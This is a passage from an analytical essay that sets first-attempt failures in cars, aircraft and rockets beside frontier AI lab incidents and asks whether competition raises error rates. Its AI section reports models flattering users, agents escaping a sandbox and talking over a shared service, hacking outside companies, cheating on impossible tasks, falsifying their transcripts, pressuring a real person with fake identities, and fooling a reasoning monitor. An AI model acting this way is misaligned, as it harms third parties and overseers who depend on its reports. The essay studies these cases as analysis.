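Waymo took 11 years to get from its first experiments to a driverless service open to the public, which began in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. It then expanded faster and faster:

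| Date | Total miles with nobody at the wheel |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million |
| December 2023 (published) | 7.1 million |
| June 2024 | 22.2 million |
| December 2025 | More than 170 million |
| March 2026 | More than 220 million |

The first of these figures comes from Waymo (2023). The Verge Today, Hawkins and EVwire report the others, which also come from the company. Most of the early miles were in Phoenix. By June 2024 Waymo had driven 15.4 million miles there but only 14,000 in Austin, where it was just starting.

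Waymo judges its safety by comparing its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance on ordinary streets in the same cities. Up to March 2026, it reports 94 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than it estimates for human drivers, and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag went off.

The first percentage is based on very few crashes. Waymo had 47 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, according to its dashboard, or 45 fewer according to EVwire. That implies about 50 crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. A number as small as three could be partly luck, but even if Waymo's true average over that distance were nine, its rate would still be more than 80 per cent below the human one. The evidence from single cities is much weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes where human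 drivers would have had about 1.2, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). By the formula used for the vaccine tests, human drivers would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time.

Deaths are even harder to compare because so few are expected. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and at that rate there would be fewer than three over all the miles Waymo has driven.

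A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covering an earlier 56.7 million miles, found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 per cent fewer injuries to pedestrians than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Hawkins mentions that some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete, though Waymo (2025) publishes files that let outsiders repeat the calculations. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the advantage over a sober person in a new car is probably smaller. On the whole, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong, though it would be more convincing if it came from independent researchers.

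Waymo has had failures too. In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 cars, some of which had run into gates and chains. In December it recalled about 3,000 because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district had recorded about 20 such cases, several of them after an update meant to fix the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board began investigating in January 2026. That month a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal safety regulators opened another investigation.

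These recalls were software updates, which Waymo can send to the whole fleet at once. But every car also has the same flaw until the company finds it.

### Three firms in one race

Competition did not force every company to take the same risks. In 2018 Cruise kept two people in its test cars while Uber had cut back to one. In 2023 Waymo was driving on the same San Francisco streets as Cruise, under the same regulators.

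The reason Waymo did better is less clear. It started six years before Uber and had Google's money, so it was under less pressure to rush, much as Airbus was under less pressure than Boeing. Its managers may have been more careful than Uber's, or they might have behaved the same way if they had been behind. Luck also played a part, because the human driver in San Francisco could have thrown the pedestrian in front of a Waymo taxi, and nobody knows how its software would have responded. We can't separate these explanations with only three companies and two failures, each of which resulted from a single crash.

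The industry was able to recover from both failures, though that did not help Herzberg or the woman in San Francisco. A car crash harms only a few people at a time, whereas a failure in a general-purpose AI model might harm many. Regulators could also suspend one driverless car company while the others kept operating. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, even as Cruise collapsed. Uber sold its driverless unit in 2020, and since 2025 its customers in Austin and Atlanta have been able to book a Waymo car through its app.

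## Frontier AI laboratories, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI companies release new models every few months and can usually withdraw one within a day or so. They therefore get many more first attempts than de Havilland or NASA had, and most of their failures have done little damage. Up to 2025, the best-known failures were products that behaved badly in public. In 2026, several companies found that models they were still testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

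### Bing and Bard

OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular within weeks of its release in November 2022, and Google's managers saw it as a threat to their search business. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft showed a version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that he wanted people to know his company had made Google dance.

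Google's chatbot Bard first failed in an advertisement, where it credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004, which anyone could have checked in a few minutes. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google had not yet opened Bard to the public, so this was more a hurried announcement than a failed product.

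In long conversations, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some of its first users, and it urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and admitted that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

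Microsoft had received warnings. In November 2022 a user in India complained on one of its forums that a test version gave rude replies, and the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft not to rush. Microsoft's model would have been erratic even without competition from Google, since nobody knew how to make a model fully reliable. But longer test conversations would very likely have exposed the problem, and the cap on questions required no research. Of the AI failures so far, Bing's is the most clearly linked to competition with a rival.

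### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

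A second, franker account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that the ratings and some other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the part of the score that had limited flattery.

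The update then passed its tests for much the same reason. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a flattering model should do well in such a trial, so this was a poor way to catch the flaw. None of the formal tests before release measured flattery, although OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI favored the good numbers over their impressions and released the update. It has since called this the wrong decision.

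The account does not mention a rival or a deadline. OpenAI wanted a product that people would like, as would a company without competitors, though perhaps less urgently. Delay would not have helped unless somebody also gave the testers' impressions more weight, because the same tests would have produced the same results a month later. OpenAI now promises to hold back a release because of such impressions, even when the metrics look good.

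### The Hugging Face break-in

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Companies test how well agents can attack computers by giving them practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. During these tests, they switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for hacking, to measure everything it can do. The sandbox is then the main protection for everyone else.

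In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had tested the sandbox and expected it to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software, and this service had flaws that nobody knew about. The agents used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

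Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

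Many of the agents had been working on tasks that they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. These agents looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the right answers. However, they had read online that the scoring software might also check how an agent had found its answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

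OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July alarm did not grasp what the messages meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged odd activity, and staff traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
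| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the shared service, which had crashed | It closed the known gaps and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | An alarm revealed an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems | It stopped the test and found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files |

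OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its tests a week after the attack had ended. The company already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this incident.

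Almost all the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR focused on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not set out to confirm the company's account. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. Still, OpenAI's admissions about May and June are believable because they embarrass the company.

### One contractor and four laboratories

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to look through its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed. A contractor called Irregular had built the tests. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection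 was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

One model, Mythos 5, put malicious software on a public site where programmers download code, and 15 real systems ran it. Another, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and continued. A third, which Anthropic had not released, stopped after concluding that its target was real.

Anthropic at first called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had reason to think everything they found was part of the exercise. It changed its mind in September. By then it had found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. Its researchers had also re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable, so its repeated statements that it was in a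 simulation probably didn't cause it to continue. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and recklessness. Even the third model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of the re-runs. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this serious.

Anthropic's own monitoring had not found the incidents either. The office of Rep. Casar of Texas complained in a letter that nothing in the company's answers suggested its systems would ever have caught them.

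Other companies had used the same contractor, Irregular. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during an Irregular test, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in tests by Irregular. Google did so only after the Wall Street Journal had asked. OpenAI has also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Four competing laboratories had relied on the same firm to keep their models off the internet, much as six makers of polio vaccine had relied on the same assumption about formaldehyde in 1955.

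Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg event in November that his firm had set up the isolation of its tests incorrectly and that the fix took less than a day. If the problem was that simple, checking the connection before each test would probably have caught it. Irregular's tests had been giving Anthropic's models internet access since at least January.

Lahav blames the settings, not the models. That fairly explains how these models reached the internet, but not what they did there. It also fits the Hugging Face case badly, because those agents had to break through controls, and it doesn't cover a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. AP reports that the model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. Anthropic found it very hard to steer the model away from the attack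 once it had begun.

### More cases, and how serious they were

Models have also reached real systems outside hacking tests. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be testing example tasks on random web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam. Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

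The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. This lapse was unrelated to escapes, but as with the open internet connection, the company wrongly assumed that its safeguard was on.

OpenAI had named impossible tasks as a cause of the Hugging Face breach. Less than two months later, outside researchers deliberately repeated the mistake of setting one. On 20 October, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential data. The firm Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article based on a BleepingComputer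 report. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

All these failures were recoverable. The known damage was mostly stolen data and passwords, some deleted records and the cost of cleaning up. The companies could study the failures, repair their systems and continue testing, though whether this teaches them enough about more capable models is a separate question.

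But recovery depended on accurate records, and the agents at OpenAI put a lot of work into falsifying theirs because they expected the scoring software to read them. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor missed the attack because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated.

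### Did the race cause the escapes?

A column in Business Standard attributes the Hugging Face breach to the race with China, in which speed comes before safety. It offers no evidence that a rival or a deadline affected OpenAI's test. OpenAI's reports mention neither, though the company restarted its hacking tests only two days after taking the compromised service offline.

Bloomberg reports that Lahav blamed time pressures at Irregular as well as human error. This is the most direct evidence linking haste to any of the escapes, but it is weak. The remarks Bloomberg quotes mention only a misunderstanding, and Bloomberg does not say who was pressing the firm or what deadline it faced.

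The better evidence concerns training. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on thousands of practice tasks, called environments. If a task is badly designed, a model can get a high score by cheating, and the training then makes cheating more likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

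To find out how much it matters when training rewards cheating, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that did so. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The company suspects that leftover flaws in its environments contributed to the real incidents, but its September assessment found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. OpenAI also saw cheating and unauthorised messages increase during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

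Anthropic does not say why it produced environments so quickly, but competition is a likely reason. A laboratory with no rivals might also have been surprised by the unknown flaws in OpenAI's shared service, but it would have had less reason to leave its monitors off or to keep a test running after the alarm in June. Correcting either mistake would have taken some time and money but no new discovery, much like the repairs Uber made to its driverless cars after the Tempe crash.

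### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Competition has affected what laboratories promise. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). A new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that it dropped the pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

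PC Gamer quotes the policy's fuller argument that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This worry is reasonable, and close to Yudkowsky's point that the leader cannot wait long. But every company in a race can make the same argument, including the one that is ahead.

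Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both held work back in the months that followed:

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| From 23 July | Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by the end of August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
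| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | About two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and tests of its most capable models with tools | Until it had more safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced |

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. According to *Anthropic*, a Greek news report from Newsbomb, the company disclosed in documents for its planned share offering that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft.

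These were real sacrifices, which suggests that competitors can sometimes stop. But the pauses were short, most covered only part of a company's work, most followed an embarrassing incident, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. In August the two rivals were both holding work back, so neither had to fall behind the other. Their behaviour that month is therefore weak evidence about whether either would stop for long on its own.

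In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside each company, agreement within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. The last two require rivals to agree, but Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

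OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of these, because the company made it before customers had the model. OpenAI said that the model was much better at completing tasks but had also done things it was not authorised to do. The company's own researchers had raised concerns, and these were enough to delay the release. Seventeen months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

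## How often first attempts succeed: counts instead of chosen cases

Eight hand-picked cases cannot give a failure rate, partly because failures are better documented than successes. A disaster leads to an inquiry, lawsuits and several books, while historians have much less material on an airliner that works.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 first attempts fail, a failure rate of 10 per cent, and somebody writes up half of the failures but only one in 50 of the successes. A reader who collects every account will find 50 failures and 18 successes, and may conclude that 74 per cent of first attempts fail. If 300 of the 1,000 had failed, the same reader would find 150 failures and 14 successes, or 91 per cent. In both cases the odds of failure look 25 times higher than they are, because a failure is 25 times as likely to be written up as a success. The reader could correct for this only by knowing that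 ratio, and nobody knows it for famous engineering failures.

Counting every attempt avoids the problem of choosing cases. Orbital rocket launches suit a full count because they are hard to hide and several organisations have kept lists of them for decades.

### New rockets

After SpaceX lost its first rocket, Falcon 1, in March 2006, many people said that most new rockets fail on their first flight. But according to an article in The Space Review, the first orbital attempts of every rocket family included 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures, so slightly more than half worked. The Space Review also ran a reply objecting that the list mixed rockets developed from scratch with rockets derived from earlier ones.

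The Space Review's *First flight facts* used stricter rules. It counted only rockets that first flew between 1980 and March 2002 and did not derive directly from an existing one. This excluded the early space age, when essentially nobody knew how to build a reliable rocket. The article counted a flight as a failure if the cargo could not do its job, for example because a satellite was left in a useless orbit. Of 29 first flights, 14 (48 per cent) failed, compared with about 6 per cent of all launches since 1980. Experienced makers failed on 33 per cent of their first flights and newcomers on 73 per cent, which fits six failures in 18 flights and eight in 11.

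Two later counts come from a commercial launch database. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) covers brand-new rockets since 1990, and Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* covers those that first flew between 2010 and March 2025.

| New rockets | First flights that failed | Second flights that failed | Third flights that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to March 2002, experienced makers | 33% | 38% | Not given |
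| 1980 to March 2002, newcomers | 73% | 57% | 33% |
| 1990 to 2013, all makers | 11 of 22 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| 2010 to March 2025, all makers | 18 of 40 (45%) | 7 of 26 (27%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

Success rates improve by the third flight partly because engineers find and correct faults, and partly because of selection. A firm that loses its first two rockets may run out of money and never launch a third, so the third flights come mostly from the firms that were doing better. *First flight facts* makes this point about the newcomers. It also puts their chance of at least one failure in the first two flights at nearly 100 per cent, which is a little too high. If the two flights are independent, the figures give 1 − 0.27 × 0.43, or 88 per cent.

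Short runs of launches have misled people in the other direction too. In a 2013 article, Seradata suggested that new rockets were becoming more reliable, because only three of the ten that had first flown since 2000 had failed. In Slingshot's count, about half of the new rockets that flew after that article failed on their first flight.

The failure rate was lower again in the most recent first attempts. Between April 2025 and November 2026, 12 more new rockets made a first attempt to reach orbit and four failed. (Two of the 12 were Chinese models that could count as versions of an older rocket, and both succeeded.) Adding these to the earlier 40 gives 22 failures in 52, or 42 per cent. It is too early to call this progress, because if the true failure rate were still 45 per cent, a group of 12 would have four or fewer failures about 30 per cent of the time.

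Counting each flight as either a success or a failure is crude, as JSR's *Launch Vehicle Statistics* (2012), from a spaceflight newsletter, notes about its own tables. The tables now score a flight 0.75 if it reaches a usable orbit other than the planned one, 0.40 if the orbit is unusable, and 0.25 if the cargo never separates. Slingshot lists the first flight of Europe's Ariane 6 as a failure, although the rocket released several satellites before its upper stage failed to restart. Reclassifying one such flight changes the success rate for 40 rockets by only 2.5 percentage points, so disputes over definitions have little effect.

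The failure rate depends more on which class of launches is counted. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which forecasts the reliability of American military launches, found that four of 11 small rockets in its records had failed on their first flight. For all launches, of new and old rockets alike, Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* reports eight failures in 259 attempts, about 3 per cent. In 2026, up to late November, there were also eight failures, in 276 attempts, of which SpaceX's well-tried Falcon rockets made 126 without a loss. The industry now flies familiar rockets very reliably, but new ones still fail nearly half the time, probably in part because new companies keep entering the business.

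### Probes to Mars

Mars missions are a harsher test, because a probe has to work for most of a year before it arrives and nobody can retrieve it. The table covers launches up to 2020 whose main target was Mars. A launch counts as a success only if every spacecraft on board worked when it got there.

| Decade of launch | United States | Soviet Union and Russia | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3 of 4 | 0 of 8 | None |
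| 1970s | 3 of 4 | 0 of 7 | None |
| 1980s | None | 0 of 2 | None |
| 1990s | 2 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 2000s | 5 of 5 | None | 0 of 1 |
| 2010s | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 2020 | 1 of 1 | None | 2 of 2 |

That makes 20 successes in 47 attempts. The rule understates the success of the Soviet Union, whose orbiters returned useful data on several missions, and of Europe, which twice put an orbiter around Mars but lost the lander it carried. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union both had enormous space programmes and got very different results, as they did with their Moon rockets.

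First attempts also improved with time. The Soviet Union, the United States and Japan each failed on their first try. Europe's first mission, launched in 2003, half succeeded, and the first missions from India and the United Arab Emirates both worked. So did China's first independent mission, though China had earlier lost a small probe carried on a Russian spacecraft. These later countries could learn from what others had already done and written about, which a laboratory that is first in the world to build something cannot do.

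The American record worsened in the 1990s. Mars Observer, launched that decade as the first American mission to Mars in 17 years, is one of Yudkowsky's examples in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He attributes its failure to a slow propellant leak that ground tests could not reproduce. He says NASA had earlier probes to learn from, controlled tests, complete knowledge of the relevant physical laws, and a good grasp of how simple machinery behaves, and had thought carefully about what might go wrong. He infers that even with all of this, a new mission is not a repeat of an old one, and that no statistical guarantee carries over from tests to a flight under different conditions.

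He is right about the guarantee, but the fault may have been easier to foresee than he implies. NASA's investigators thought the project had relied too heavily on equipment and procedures from Earth satellites, whose missions were quite different. Everyone knew the flight to Mars would be long, so an engineer could have asked what 11 months would do to the valves without running a test that long.

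Yudkowsky uses Viking 1, which lost contact after a faulty software update, as an example of a repair system that disabled itself. He compares the lander's radio link to the wings of an aircraft, which hold it up but do not remove its weight. If the link breaks, the probe is as far out of reach as ever. The comparison is useful for anyone who hopes to correct an AI system after release, but Viking 1 is an odd example of failure. It was designed to last 90 days on the surface and lasted six years. The table includes it as a successful first attempt, which it was by any normal count.

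### A hundred parts

The odds that counted against the N1's 30 engines get worse as a machine gains parts. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, that it needs all of them, and that each works 99 per cent of the time regardless of the others. The chance that the whole machine works is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

To give the machine a 95 per cent chance of working, its makers would need parts that work 99.95 per cent of the time.

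Real rockets have far more than 100 parts, yet more than half of new ones work. Backups are one reason. Suppose a machine needs 100 parts, each of which fails once in 100 times, and carries a spare for every one. If the failures are independent, a part and its spare both fail once in 10,000 times, and the chance that all 100 pairs work is 99 per cent.

Testing has a similar effect. If engineers find and fix nine defects out of ten before the first flight, each part works 99.9 per cent of the time, and the machine without backups works 90 per cent of the time. But if 20 of the parts depend on a condition the tests leave out, as the valves on Mars Observer did, testing does nothing for those 20, and the machine's chance of working drops to about 75 per cent.

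Backups also help much less when one cause can break both copies. Suppose that one part failure in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a design mistake or a bad batch of metal, that always breaks the spare too. A pair now fails about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, and the machine with two of everything works 90 per cent of the time instead of 99. The two frozen sensors on the Airbus A321 failed in this way.

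Shared causes of failure make a machine without backups more likely to work. If each of the 100 parts failed just as often but they tended to fail together, the machine would fail on fewer occasions. The 37 per cent figure therefore illustrates why complexity is dangerous, but it is not a forecast for a real project.

### The Space Shuttle's first 25 flights

Success on the first flight, or the first 20, is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. NASA's Space Shuttle flew 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986 without losing a crew. According to a press report posted on collectSPACE, a website for space enthusiasts, managers at that time put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to one in 100.

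The 24 safe flights were too few to show which group was right. If the risk per flight was one in 100, the fleet had a 79 per cent chance of completing them all safely, and even at one in ten it had an 8 per cent chance. As a rule of thumb, n safe flights in a row are good evidence only that the risk is below about 3 ÷ n, which for 24 flights is one in eight. Managers would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support their figure.

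*Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth in 2003, killing another seven astronauts. The shuttles made 135 flights in all, so about one flight in 68 ended in disaster, a rate much closer to what the engineers had expected.

NASA's safety office in Houston later re-estimated the risk of the early flights using what it had learned from three decades of operation. According to collectSPACE, it put the risk of loss at one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16, so even the engineers had been far too optimistic. At those odds, two or three losses would be expected in the first 25 flights, and there was one. The chance of having one loss or none was about a quarter. NASA may have been lucky, or the later estimate may be too high,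 since analysts who know what eventually broke can exaggerate how likely it was to break.

The Aerospace Corporation bases its forecasts on "reliability growth", the idea that a rocket gets safer as people fly it and correct the defects they find. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle did not follow this pattern. Its risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger. The risk fell sharply only after events such as the two accidents made those sources obvious, and by the end of the programme it had fallen almost tenfold. It could also rise, for instance when the programme gave up some safety margin for better performance.

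There had been warnings before the *Challenger* accident. After earlier flights, engineers had found burn damage on the rubber seals in the booster rockets, the part that later failed, but managers were reassured because those flights had returned safely. Before the Apollo 1 fire, NASA had been similarly reassured by its years of using pure oxygen.

Vulcan, a newer American rocket, shows that watching a known fault is not enough either. Its maker, United Launch Alliance, is a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin and is as experienced as any. Vulcan's first four flights all reached orbit, although booster nozzles burned through on two of them, according to Mediasat's *Amazon Loses 40 Amazon Leo Satellites in Vulcan Centaur Rocket Failure* (2026). The US Space Force suspended its Vulcan launches because of the nozzles. On 15 November 2026 the fifth flight, the first of a new version,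 failed about ten minutes after lift-off while the upper stage was firing, and all 40 satellites were lost. The boosters had worked normally, and the company has not yet named a cause. It was the company's first mission failure in two decades, according to Reuters' *A Boeing-Lockheed rocket fails mid-flight, destroys payload of Amazon satellites* (2026). In Slingshot's count, 12 rockets had reached a fifth flight, and none had failed on it.

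### Which class AI belongs to

No reference class fits advanced AI well, and the estimated failure rate varies about 24-fold depending on the choice. Someone who sees each new model as a slightly better version of the last might compare its release to an ordinary rocket launch, which fails about 3 per cent of the time. If the right comparison is a new design from an experienced maker, the figure is about 33 per cent. If nobody counts as experienced, because no one has built a system that could overpower its makers, the newcomers' rate of 73 per cent may be the closest.

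All three figures measure how often a machine fails to do its job, and most rocket failures harm nobody. The risk of an irreversible disaster is the chance that the first attempt fails multiplied by the chance that such a failure is irreversible, and launch records don't measure the second number. If 73 per cent of first attempts fail and one failure in 100 is irreversible, the risk is 0.7 per cent. If only 3 per cent fail but half of those failures are irreversible, the risk is 1.5 per cent. The choice of reference class may therefore matter less than the share of failures that are irreversible.

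Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, looked at a much wider class of technologies, including the telegraph, penicillin and the laser. He thinks the first version of a major technology is almost always terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed after three weeks, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin could not make enough to save the first patient treated with it. If AI followed this pattern, the first system with a given dangerous ability would probably be too weak to do much damage, which would give people a chance to study it.

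He also gives reasons not to count on that. Poor first versions tend to improve very quickly, so there might be little time to study them. The atomic bomb was an exception, because the Americans needed a usable weapon at once and had little material to spare for a crude trial version. Korzekwa says that a state effort costing billions might likewise produce a first AI system advanced enough to be a global risk. He acknowledges that his evidence is weak, and gives about even odds that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong. His examples came mainly from a crowd-sourced list of possible sudden leaps in technology, so they have a selection effect too.

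A sensible starting estimate is that a first attempt at something really new has a chance of between a third and a half of having a serious fault that the tests missed. The estimate should be lower if the tests closely match real use and higher if they cannot. But Yudkowsky's point about guarantees applies to this estimate too. If deployment differs too much from testing for statistics to carry over, then advanced AI differs too much from rockets for their failure rate to carry over. In that case, the launch records are evidence only that competent, careful people often miss something.

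## Whether rivalry raises the rate of error

Launch records show how often new rockets fail, but not whether their makers would have done better without competitors. The eight cases can't settle this either, because rivalry usually came with other things that cause errors. The N1's engineers were racing NASA, but they were also short of money and building a far bigger rocket than they had built before. Boeing had plenty of money, but its managers still made poor choices under pressure from Airbus.

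Novelty is especially hard to separate from rivalry, because people race to build new things. Suppose new designs fail 45 per cent of the time and familiar ones 3 per cent, whether or not anyone is racing. If 80 of 100 raced projects are new designs but only 20 of 100 unhurried ones are, about 37 raced projects will fail, compared with about 11 unhurried ones. The raced projects fail about three times as often, even though rivalry has no effect in this example. To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers have to compare people who do similar work but face different amounts of competition.

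Many people who write about AI assume that rivalry raises the rate of error. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that competing to be first risks a race to the bottom in both safety practices and the rules that govern them. A mathematical version of this argument has existed since 2013.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster.

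A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, where neither knows its own capability or the other's, each team wins half the time if both take every precaution. The race is then worth 0.5 to each. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent (1 − 0.9²/2), and the race is worth 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, to that team. The other team has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5.

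When both teams are at 0.5, neither gains by changing its level alone. Staying at 0.5 is worth 0.25 to a team, while dropping to 0.4 is worth 0.238 and going back up to 0.6 is worth 0.243. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, and each team is half as well off as when both were careful.

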